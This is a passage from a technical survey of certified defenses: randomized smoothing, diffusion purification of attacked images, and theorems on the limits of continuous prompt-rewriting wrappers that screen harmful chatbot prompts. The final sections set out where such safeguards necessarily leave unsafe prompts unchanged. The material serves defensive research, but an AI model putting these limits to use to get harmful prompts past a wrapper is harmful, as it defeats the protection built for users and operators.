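| Network trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Custom denoiser, ordinary network (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary network (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser with local smoothing (2023) | – | – | 53.0% | – | – |
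| Classifier with L = 1, no noise (2026) | – | 22.4% | – | – | – |

The last row shows the network by Hu and colleagues, whose certificate needs no sampling. Smoothing is much more accurate, even with the denoiser from 2022. The same is true on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at radius 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier, while Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42).

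When a diffusion denoiser misestimates the noise, its output is the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. The classifier then receives pictures unlike those it learned from, which lowers p. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the distance between 3,000 denoised CIFAR-10 pictures and their originals grew with σ. They then searched for noise patterns whose denoised results confused the classifier most, and trained the classifier on those results. They report higher certified accuracy than all earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The improvement comes entirely from a higher p, since the constant is still 1/σ.

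### A noise level for each input

The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each one can break the guarantee, because the bound of 1/σ compares two inputs under the same noise. If an attack changes σ as well as the image, the two probabilities are averaged over different noise distributions, and the proof no longer relates them. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that this may invalidate the certificates of some earlier methods with input-dependent noise.

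Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) showed in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ can vary between inputs as long as it stays constant near the input being certified. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list and is certified to make the same choice within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the main classifier's certified radius, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up. The defended system therefore has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, with σ chosen to suit the image.

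On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1, compared with earlier methods that use input-dependent noise. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation.

### Noise after an encoder

All of this depends on adding the noise before any other processing of the image. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) tried adding it later to save time. They split a network into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a classifier, which uses those features. The encoder runs once per image, and only the classifier runs again for each noise pattern.

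Smoothing now certifies a radius R_z among the features, which says nothing yet about changes to the image. An encoder with Lipschitz constant K enlarges an image change at most K times, so

certified radius for the image = R_z/K.

(The theorem as printed assigns the constant to the classifier, but its proof uses the encoder's.)

A denoiser's constant therefore matters only when the denoiser runs before the noise is added. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 again, adding the noise before running the unconstrained DRUNet denoiser gives a certified radius of 0.58. DRUNet's local slope reached 6.1, so running it before adding the noise means dividing that radius by at least 6.1, which leaves less than 0.1.

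Rescaling the encoder doesn't change the radius for the image. Doubling all features doubles K, but the defender can then double σ for the same p, which doubles R_z too. Scaling some directions more than others does matter. If the encoder leaves one direction unchanged and shrinks the others to a tenth, K is still 1, but classes that differ in those other directions end up close together and are easy to confuse once noise is added.

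Zeng and colleagues therefore built the encoder from orthogonal layers, which preserve length in every direction. They replaced ReLU with an operation that sorts small groups of numbers, which also preserves length. Where a shortcut bypasses layers, they took a weighted average of the two paths, which keeps the constant at 1 or below but may shrink some differences.

On CIFAR-10, they made half of the blocks of a ResNet-18 orthogonal and compared it with ordinary smoothing at the image:

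| σ | Average certified radius, noise on image | Noise on features | Seconds per image, noise on image | Noise on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.533 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 13.0 | 8.0 |

The time fell by about a third, and the average radius by 2% to 6%. The saving came from skipping layers rather than from a smaller input, since the feature list was about ten times as long as the image. Moving the noise deeper, past 13 of 18 blocks, cut the time to about 6 seconds but reduced the radius at σ = 0.25 to 0.387. The network's accuracy without noise fell from 93% to 79%, because deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and less expressive. On ImageNet, the method roughly halved the time and lowered the average radius by 9% to 19%.

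This saving is modest compared with the risk of relying on the encoder's constant. Without a proven K for the encoder, the defense would have no certificate, whereas smoothing at the image works with any network.

### How the base classifier's constant affects sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. This limit can be closer to the true value when the base classifier's output varies less between copies.

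The base classifier's own Lipschitz constant matters here after all. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use a classical inequality for Gaussian noise, which implies that a score with constant L satisfies

variance of the score over noisy copies ≤ σ²L².

The variance of a score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so at σ = 0.25 the inequality is informative only when L is below 2. With L = 0.2, it limits the variance to 0.0025. Delattre and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound as their confidence bound. For 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, it puts the estimate within 0.021 of the true value when the measured variance is 0.25, and within 0.004 when it is 0.0025.

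A defender can average the scores over the noisy copies or, as Cohen and colleagues do, count each copy as a full vote for its top class. Suppose there are two classes and the winner's score is normally distributed over the copies, with mean 0.52 and standard deviation 0.02. Averaging the scores gives 0.52, and Φ⁻¹(0.52) is only 0.05. If votes are counted instead, the winner gets 84% of them, and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Voting therefore gives a larger margin, but it also raises the variance per copy from 0.0004 to 0.13.

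For each image, Delattre and colleagues use a small first sample to choose among these options and others in between. With the diffusion denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet, the gains ranged from 0 to 2.3 percentage points.

Knowing L can also tighten the bound on the averaged score's constant. That constant is at most about 0.4/σ whatever the value of L, and it is also at most L. Delattre and colleagues derived a bound smaller than both. It helps most when the two limits are equal, where it is 21% lower and so gives a radius about 26% larger. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with a constant of 5, using the ordinary margin certificate without Φ⁻¹. At radius 0.25, they certified 27.2% of images using the network's constant alone, 28.2% using smoothing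 alone, and 39.1% using both. The combination took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.004 seconds for the network's constant alone, which requires no sampling.

For ordinary networks, no useful bound on L exists. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product of the layer constants for a ResNet-110 was about 10¹⁰ or more, whether or not the network had trained on noise. Searches for the steepest change near an image found a local constant of about 235 without noise in training, 27 with σ = 0.12 and 3.8 with σ = 1. Training on noise seems to flatten the network considerably. Radii calculated from these local estimates are closer to what attacks achieve, but they are not certificates.

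### The price in evaluations and certainty

Cohen and colleagues certified each image with 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Each copy requires more computation with a diffusion denoiser. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on a faster graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

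The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, as they would from a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, the lower confidence limit for p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure probability. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.1%, the limit is 0.99993 and the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

Classifying without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and got 65% right. The procedure declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by staying just inside the certified radius, where the right class may have barely more than half the votes. The defense then often declines to answer, though it doesn't give a wrong answer.

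Hu and colleagues object that a certificate with any chance of being wrong, even below 0.1%, is unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the chance requires many more noisy copies. But when all copies agree, cutting the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy changed little with α. The total number of copies is the larger obstacle, because a classifier with L = 1 needs only one evaluation per certificate.

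## Diffusion purification: a defense that contracts but does not return the clean image

Diffusion purification also adds noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model, but it does this only once and classifies the result. This takes far less computation than voting over thousands of noisy copies. Without the vote, the smoothing certificate does not apply, so any robustness has to come from what the purifier does to the image.

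*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version. It turns the input x into √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, then runs the diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level down to zero. Each of the many small steps subtracts part of the model's estimated noise and adds some fresh random noise. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copy is a distance of about 9 from the clean image, while a typical attack moves the image by about 1.

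Diffusion purification was meant to drown the attack in noise and then recover the clean picture by denoising. Nie and colleagues observed that their purified images "match the clean images", and *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes denoising as moving an attacked image back to the domain of clean ones.

Nie and colleagues proved two supporting theorems. The first is that adding noise makes the distribution of attacked images more similar to that of clean images, which doesn't imply that any particular image returns to its original. The second bounds the distance between the purified and the clean image by the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is never smaller than the attack, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

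### How stronger attacks lowered the first results

DiffPure classified 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable network with adversarial training. But an attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory to compute. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second differential equation for the gradient, and the accuracy of this method depends on the numerical solver.

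Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient directly through a chain with fewer denoising steps. Both methods averaged the gradient over many noise draws. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the original gradients and 46.84% with the new ones. *ADBM* (2024) used the full chain and measured 45.83%.

### Farther from the clean image

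Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether purification brings attacked images closer to the clean ones. They compared three versions of purification. DDPM adds noise at the start and in every denoising step. DDIM adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically. The reverse-only version skips the initial noise and applies DDPM's denoising steps directly to the input.

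| Version | Distance to clean CIFAR-10 image before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 | 3.64 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 | 3.08 |
| DDIM | 1.08 | 2.81 |

All three moved the attacked images farther from the originals. On ImageNet, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. With DDPM on CIFAR-10, a visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

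The same happens with random changes. When each pixel value changed by up to 8/255, the purified images ended up 3.60 from the originals. Purification reduced the distance only when the changes were much larger. For changes of up to 32/255, the distance fell from 4.02 to 3.82, and for changes of up to 128/255, it fell from 16.05 to 9.31. The purifier can remove heavy noise, but it adds more error than it removes when the changes are as small as those in an attack.

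Liu and Wei also used a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ in the features a network extracts. Purified images were closer to clean ones by this measure, but the measure did not predict robustness. The reverse-only version scored 0.150 with 20 denoising steps and 0.201 with 150, where a lower score means closer to the clean images. Its accuracy under attack was 3.5% with 20 steps and 43.0% with 150.

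### Holding the noise fixed

To find out where the robustness comes from, Liu and Wei purified many slightly disturbed copies of the same image. The copies started at a distance of 1.004 from their center. Purification increased this distance to 3.282 when each run used fresh noise, but reduced it to 0.241 when every run used the same noise. The noise draws accounted for about 170 times as much variance in the outputs as the differences between the inputs did.

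When the purifier draws fresh noise on each run, it has no finite Lipschitz constant K in the usual sense, because two runs on the same image give outputs about √2 · 3.282 = 4.6 apart. Once the noise is fixed, the purifier is an ordinary map D. It contracts the neighborhood of a clean image x around D(x), which lies several units from x.

A map can shrink an attack's effect without returning the clean input. For example, let D(x) = 5 + 0.2 · (x − 1), and suppose an attack moves the clean input from 1 to 2. D maps 1 to 5 and 2 to 5.2. The attack's effect shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but the attacked input's distance from the clean input grows from 1 to 4.2. The defense works if the network gives both 5 and 5.2 the correct label for 1.

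### The compression rate

Liu and Wei measure the contraction by the compression rate of a disturbance η,

compression rate = dist(D(x + η), D(x)) / |η|,

with the noise fixed. They average this rate over random disturbances and over images. The local Lipschitz constant depends on the largest such ratio near x, so it can be far above the average. For DDPM with 100 steps, the average rate was 0.231. It barely depended on the noise draw and stayed between 0.230 and 0.239 for disturbances of 2/255 to 16/255.

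They then attacked each purifier using the same fixed noise for the attack and the test. The table gives the average compression rate and the accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Version and measure | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, compression rate | 0.552 | 0.420 | 0.299 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| DDPM, accuracy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
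| Reverse-only, compression rate | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Reverse-only, accuracy | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| DDIM, compression rate | 0.641 | 0.499 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| DDIM, accuracy | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |

All three versions lie close to a single S-shaped curve. Halving a disturbance barely improves accuracy, and most of the improvement comes once the rate drops below about 0.3. The curve roughly reaches the accuracy on clean images when extended to a rate of zero.

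The S shape comes from the classifier. Each image has a smallest disturbance that fools the classifier, and these sizes cluster around a typical value. If a purifier shrinks an attack to 0.231 of its size, the attack should fail on every image whose smallest successful disturbance is larger than the shrunken attack. As the rate falls, few images become safe at first, then many at once as the shrunken attack drops below the typical size.

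This gives a way to predict accuracy under attack without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei measured the smallest successful disturbance around each purified clean image and used the share of these larger than the shrunken attack size as the predicted accuracy. For 100 steps, they predicted 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for the reverse-only version (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%). The first two predictions were too high, as expected if attackers find directions in which the purifier shrinks disturbances less than average.

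### Why denoising contracts

A diffusion model learns the score, the direction in which an image's probability increases fastest. Each denoising step moves the image a little in this direction. Where the directions at neighboring points converge, the step brings the points closer together.

Liu and Wei explain the effect with normally distributed data. A step of size h along the score multiplies a disturbance in a given direction by

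1 − h / (variance of the data in that direction).

Suppose the data have 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in 40 directions and 0.1 in all others. With h = 0.001, each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.999 in the 40 directions and by 0.9 in the rest. After 100 steps, about 90% of the disturbance's original size remains in the 40 directions, which lead from one plausible image to another, and almost none remains in the rest, which lead away from the clean data.

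Photographs are not normally distributed, but Liu and Wei derive a similar result for diffusion models. The initial scaling by √α shrinks disturbances by at most about a tenth, so nearly all the contraction happens during denoising. Denoising shrinks disturbances that lead away from the set of plausible images. For disturbances along that set, it only undoes the initial scaling, so they come out at roughly their original size.

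### Why the rate gives no certificate

The value 0.231 is an average over random directions, so it does not bound the local Lipschitz constant, which depends on the worst direction. If it were a bound, a classifier with a certified radius of 0.24 at D(x) would have a certified radius of 0.24/0.231, or about 1.04, behind the purifier.

For example, suppose a map shrinks disturbances to a fifth of their length in 3,071 directions and enlarges them sixfold in the remaining one. The map's rate for a random disturbance is typically about 0.23, the same as DDPM's. Random sampling would almost never reveal the one bad direction, but an attacker who finds it can turn a disturbance of length 0.1 into one of length 0.6.

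A large gap can arise without such a contrived map. For the normally distributed data, the typical rate after 100 steps is about 0.10, but the local constant is 0.90. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, a diffusion purifier has directions in which its rate is close to 1, so its local constant is at least about 1. A certificate based on that constant could not exceed the classifier's own radius at D(x). Even that would require a proven bound for every point in the neighborhood, whereas the analysis is an approximation at single points.

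### Should the attacker know the noise?

The accuracies in the table are far below those in ordinary tests, where the attacker doesn't know which noise the purifier will draw. Liu and Wei ran both kinds of test:

| Purifier | Noise unknown, no averaging | Noise unknown, gradient averaged over draws | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| Guided diffusion, ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

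The ImageNet tests allowed changes of up to 4/255 and used approximate gradients, because full gradients took too much computation.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently found the same drop. On CIFAR-10, their DDPM purifier's accuracy under attack fell from 47.27% against averaged gradients to 16.8% against an attacker who knew all the noise. DDIM's fell from 42.19% to 4.98%. DDPM kept much of its robustness if the attacker knew only the initial noise or only the noise in the denoising steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier does well in ordinary tests mainly because its randomness steers attackers away from the most effective direction.

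Averaging gradients doesn't solve the attacker's problem because the best attack differs from draw to draw. Liu and Wei found a correlation of 0.08 between attacks computed for two different draws. An attack computed from averaged gradients had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for the draw used in the test. In their geometric model, an attack succeeds when its component in the most damaging direction passes a threshold, and at a correlation of 0.17, that component is about a sixth of the attack's length.

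Researchers disagree about whether a fair test should let the attacker know the noise. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic when the attacker knows the seed of the random number generator. *PurSAMERE* describes such a test as possibly less practical but useful as a reliable lower bound. The opposing argument is that a defender can draw new noise after the attacker has submitted the image, so the randomness is a legitimate part of the defense. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) tune the amount of noise in *Purify++*. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 90.51% with deterministic denoising, 92.98% with the usual amount of noise and 93.36% with three quarters of that amount.

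*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents see, and it still averages the attacker's objective over noise draws.

The known-noise test is the right way to judge whether the purifier contracts attacks, because fresh noise hides the contraction. The averaged attack is closer to the real threat for a system that keeps its noise secret, but its results depend on how much computation the attacker uses. When Liu and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps with 10 draws each to 200 steps with 20 draws, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 55.96% to 48.93%. In the tests on web pages, continuing the attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15. Such attacks take a lot of computation, though. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to run the stronger one on 1,024 ImageNet pictures.

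Secret noise also protects less if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the system misclassifies an attacked picture in 30% of noise draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one error.

### What the contraction costs on clean images

A defense can be locally contractive and still leave clean images unchanged. The scanned-page defense, for example, returns clean pixels exactly and has a local Lipschitz constant of 0 around them. But a diffusion model has no list of clean images to preserve, and it pulls nearby inputs toward points other than the clean images.

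In Liu and Wei's tests, the classifier labeled 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly on its own, but only about 86% after DDPM purification. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.5% to between 67% and 69%. Adding more noise lowers clean accuracy further. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise time from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, while accuracy under one type of attack rose from 77.43% to 81.40%.

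At the opposite extreme, Zhang and colleagues point out that running a deterministic version of the diffusion process forward and then backward restores the input exactly, so it would preserve clean images but also leave every attack intact.

A map that contracts everywhere can leave at most one image unchanged. The measured displacements also show that the purifier D cannot contract at the rate of 0.231 everywhere. If D moves two clean photographs that are 20 apart by about 3.6 each, their outputs are still at least 12.8 apart, so D must have a slope of at least 0.64 somewhere on the line between them. The rate of 0.231 describes only typical directions near clean images.

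### A deterministic purifier

*PurSAMERE* avoids the dispute about randomness by using the same noise samples every time and letting the attacker know them. It searches within a fixed distance of the input, the purification radius, for an image that the diffusion model reconstructs well. It scores each candidate by adding four noise patterns separately, denoising each result and averaging the squared reconstruction errors. For weak noise, this average tends to be lowest near peaks of the data's probability density, where images are most typical.

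The network's mistakes can create false low points in the error that the search minimizes. To favor broad valleys over narrow dips, the search begins each step by moving in the direction that increases this error fastest, then measures the slope there and uses it to update the image. It passes through 232 noise levels, from strong to weak.

The table compares its results on CIFAR-10 with those of Liu and colleagues. In every attack, the attacker knows the noise and can make changes of up to 8/255.

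| Purifier | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94% | 16.8% |
| DDIM | 88.38% | 4.98% |
| DDIM, trained on attacked images | 88.77% | 39.16% |
| *PurSAMERE*, radius 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| *PurSAMERE*, radius 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| *PurSAMERE*, radius 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

A larger radius lets the search undo larger disturbances. These attacks can move an image by up to 1.74, so with a radius of 2, the search is sure to reach a peak only if it lies within 0.26 of the clean image. With a radius of 3, the peak can be up to 1.26 away. But the larger radius also lets the search move clean images farther, and accuracy on them falls by 5.5 percentage points.

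The accuracy figures under attack are probably too high. The attacker computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, which is a rough approximation. Lee and Kim showed that approximate gradients can overstate accuracy. Switching to direct gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 81.45% to 46.84%, and that of another purifier, DISCO, from 47.18% to 0%. *PurSAMERE* kept 67.9% accuracy when the attack ran for 200 steps instead of 20, but the extra steps used the same approximation. Its classifier had also trained on purified images, so the purifier may not account for all of the improvement.

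*PurSAMERE* is deterministic, but that doesn't give it a useful Lipschitz constant either. Under idealized conditions, its search provably approaches a density peak as the noise goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how far apart two nearby inputs can end up. If an input lies between two peaks, a small change to it can change which peak the search finds. The purification radius keeps any input from moving by more than 3, so an attack of length ε can separate the outputs by at most 6 + ε, the same kind of bound that Jalal and colleagues derived for projections. That separation is far too large for the certified radii that current classifiers reach on CIFAR-10.

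## Prompt-rewriting wrappers: the theorems

A diffusion purifier alters every picture, even clean ones. A chatbot designer may instead want a defense that returns ordinary prompts word for word and rewrites only the dangerous ones. In April 2026, Bhatt and colleagues proved that no continuous defense of this kind can bring every prompt below a chosen level of harm. They call such a defense a wrapper because it surrounds a finished model without changing it. Some of their theorems depend on the wrapper's Lipschitz constant K, and they describe the choice of K as a dilemma for the designer.

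The theorems use a harm score f(x), which measures how far the model's response to the prompt x departs from acceptable behavior. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ, unsafe if its score is above τ, and on the boundary if its score is exactly τ. The wrapper D preserves utility if D(x) = x for every safe prompt, and it is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues assume that f and D are continuous and that at least one safe and one unsafe prompt exist. They also assume that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is a single piece, like a line or a plane.

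### Why a prompt at the threshold stays unchanged

The proof has four steps.

1. Every safe prompt has only safe prompts in its immediate neighborhood. If f(x) is below τ, continuity keeps the score below τ at all points close enough to x.
2. Some prompt z outside the safe region has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise every prompt outside would have a neighborhood free of safe prompts, and the space would fall into two separate pieces.
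3. The score of z is exactly τ. It cannot be below τ, because z is not safe, and it cannot be above τ, because safe prompts arbitrarily close to z all score below τ.
4. D leaves z unchanged. It keeps the safe prompts near z where they are, so if it moved z somewhere else, it would have to jump at z.

So z still scores τ after the defense, and D is not complete. The last two steps apply to every boundary prompt that has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, so D often has to leave the entire boundary unchanged.

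For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Any continuous D that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues show with similar examples that the proof needs each of its assumptions. A discontinuous D can leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send the rest to 0. Without utility preservation, D can replace every prompt with the same safe one, but then every user gets the same reply. If the space consists of two separate points, one safe and one unsafe, a continuous D can send the unsafe point to the safe one.

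The theorem does not imply that any prompt still scores above the threshold after the defense is applied. On the same line, D(x) = min(x, 0.5) leaves safe prompts unchanged, has K = 1 and lowers every unsafe prompt to exactly 0.5. It is incomplete only because completeness requires a score strictly below τ. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is harmless if responses at the threshold are harmless. On their website, in *The Engineering Prescription*, they advise setting τ so that a response at that level is a polite refusal.

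A defense that may alter safe prompts slightly has more freedom. Suppose D may change the score of a safe prompt by at most ε. Because f and D are continuous, the same limit holds at z, so

f(D(z)) ≥ τ − ε.

Bhatt and colleagues write that the impossibility result still holds under this relaxation. This is true for ε = 0, since a defense that rewords safe prompts but keeps their scores still leaves some boundary prompt at τ. For any ε > 0, only the bound holds. For example, on the line, D(x) = min(x, 0.4) changes the score of a safe prompt by less than 0.1, and every output scores 0.4 or less. This defense is continuous and complete with K = 1, but it alters safe prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

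The original theorem can still apply when a wrapper rewrites prompts at random. Let g(x) be the average harm score of the rewrites of x. If g is continuous and equals f on safe prompts, the same argument gives a boundary prompt z with g(z) = τ. Either the rewrites of z score exactly τ with probability 1, or some score above τ. The theorem may not apply if the wrapper's probabilities jump from one prompt to the next, since g may then be discontinuous. In a conversation, the theorem applies separately to each turn, even if the score and the wrapper depend on earlier turns.

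### How far below the threshold a wrapper can push

The unchanged prompt z also limits what D can do to its neighbors. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the harm score. Since D(z) = z, the output D(x) lies within K · dist(x, z) of z. Its score therefore differs from τ by at most L times that distance, which gives

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK · dist(x, z).

For example, if L = 2 and K = 1.5, a prompt at a distance of 0.1 from z cannot end up with a score below τ − 0.3. Since a score of τ − 0.3 is safe, the inequality limits how far below the threshold D can bring a prompt but does not prevent D from making the prompt safe.

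Bhatt and colleagues note in *T2 · ε-Robust Constraint*, another page of their website, that the bound is tight. For example, let f(x) = x on the whole line and τ = 0, so that positive prompts are unsafe. Suppose D leaves negative numbers unchanged and sends each positive x to −Kx, for some K of at least 1. The prompt 0.1 then ends up at −0.1 if K = 1 and at −0.5 if K = 5, exactly as low as the bound allows. Only the prompt 0 stays at the threshold, and a larger K pushes positive prompts further into the safe region.

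K cannot be below 1 for any of these wrappers, because utility preservation requires D to leave more than one prompt unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues also show that if some prompt scores below τ − ε, the band of prompts scoring between τ − ε and τ contains a ball of radius ε/(4L) and so has positive volume. They present this band as a region that the defense cannot push far from the threshold. But they also point out that the prompts in it that score below τ are safe, and that D leaves them unchanged because utility preservation requires it. The size of the band depends only on the harm score, so K has no effect on it.

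### When unsafe prompts survive

For some wrappers, Bhatt and colleagues can prove that a whole region of prompts stays strictly above τ. The displacement bound, applied to z, says that D can move a prompt x by at most (K + 1) · dist(x, z). How much this helps depends on how quickly harm changes in the direction of the move. The defense-path constant ℓ is the smallest number such that

|f(D(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ℓ · dist(D(x), x) for every prompt x.

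It is at most L, and it can be much smaller if D mostly changes features of the prompt that have little to do with harm. For example, a wrapper that corrects the grammar of a request for help stealing a password may change many words without making the response any safer.

Together, the two bounds give

f(D(x)) ≥ f(x) − ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z).

If the score of x exceeds τ by more than ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z), x therefore remains unsafe after the defense. Since f is continuous, the same is true of all prompts close enough to x, so x lies in a region of positive volume where every prompt remains unsafe after the defense.

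To find out whether such prompts exist, let G be the slope of f at z in the steepest direction. Suppose G is 4, ℓ is 1 and K is 2. At a small distance of 0.1 from z in that direction, the score is about τ + 0.4. D can move the prompt by at most 0.3 and so lower its score by at most 0.3, which leaves it about 0.1 above the threshold. In general, unsafe prompts survive near z whenever

G > ℓ(K + 1).

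Solving for K gives the threshold constant

K* = G/ℓ − 1,

which is 3 in this example. If K is below K*, some unsafe prompts survive. If K is at least K*, this argument no longer shows that any do.

Since K is at least 1, it can be below K* only if ℓ is less than half of G. If ℓ equals L, K cannot be below K*, because G cannot exceed L. For example, on a line with the score f(x) = x, every move changes the score at the full rate, so ℓ and L are both 1 for any wrapper that changes at least one prompt. The theorem applies only when a prompt can change in several directions and D moves it in one where harm changes slowly.

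### Projections onto the safe side

If the harm score is linear, we can compare K* with the constant a defense needs. Let the prompts form a plane with coordinates (a, b), and let f(a, b) = τ + G · a. Prompts with a < 0 are safe, and the boundary is the line a = 0.

For this score, the simplest defense moves each unsafe prompt straight to the nearest point on the boundary, so (a, b) becomes (0, b). This is a projection onto a half-plane, which is convex, so K = 1, the smallest possible constant. Every unsafe prompt ends up at exactly τ, however large G is, so none remains unsafe. Because D moves prompts in the direction in which harm falls fastest, ℓ equals G and K* is 0.

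Suppose that D moves unsafe prompts to the boundary at an angle θ to the steepest direction, perhaps because it can only edit certain features of a prompt. If a prompt's harm score is G · a above the threshold, D has to move the prompt a distance of a/cos θ, which shifts it by a · tan θ along the boundary. The score falls by G · cos θ per unit of distance, so ℓ = G · cos θ and K* = 1/cos θ − 1. The Lipschitz constant of the projection is larger than K*, at 1/cos θ.

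| Angle θ | ℓ as a share of G | K* | Constant of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 4.76 | 5.76 |

No defense that brings a prompt to the boundary at this angle can have a smaller constant than the projection's. At 60°, for example, the defense moves the prompt (1, 0) to (0, 1.73) but must leave the boundary point (0, −0.58) where it is. This increases the distance between them from 1.15 to 2.31, so K must be at least 2.

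For a wrapper that moves prompts at 60°, K = 1.5 is therefore above K* = 1, but the wrapper still cannot bring every unsafe prompt to the boundary. K* is too low because the displacement bound uses only one unchanged prompt, z, so it allows D to send x to the far side of z, which the other unchanged prompts on the boundary may rule out. The condition K ≥ K* is necessary but not sufficient for a defense that leaves nothing above τ.

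K* depends on the defense as well as the model. Turning the direction of movement from 60° to 0° lowers K* from 1 to 0, although the harm score is the same. Bhatt and colleagues call the surface "isotropic" when ℓ = L and "anisotropic" when ℓ is smaller. The linear score can fit either description, depending on the direction in which D moves the prompts, although the terms suggest that the difference lies in f.

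If the safe region is curved, projection to the nearest point may need a larger K. If the set of prompts with scores of at most τ has reach R, Federer's bound limits the constant to R/(R − r) for prompts up to a distance r away. This bound depends on the shape of the safe region, not on the slope G.

A continuous defense D cannot succeed for some shapes of the unsafe set. Suppose the unsafe prompts fill a disk in the plane, with safe prompts all around it, and D leaves the surroundings and the edge of the disk unchanged. If D's outputs missed a point of the disk, one could move them all continuously onto the edge along rays from that point. Applying D and then this move would map the whole disk continuously to its edge while leaving the edge in place, which Brouwer's no-retraction theorem rules out. Every prompt in the disk, including the most harmful one, is therefore the output of some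 input.

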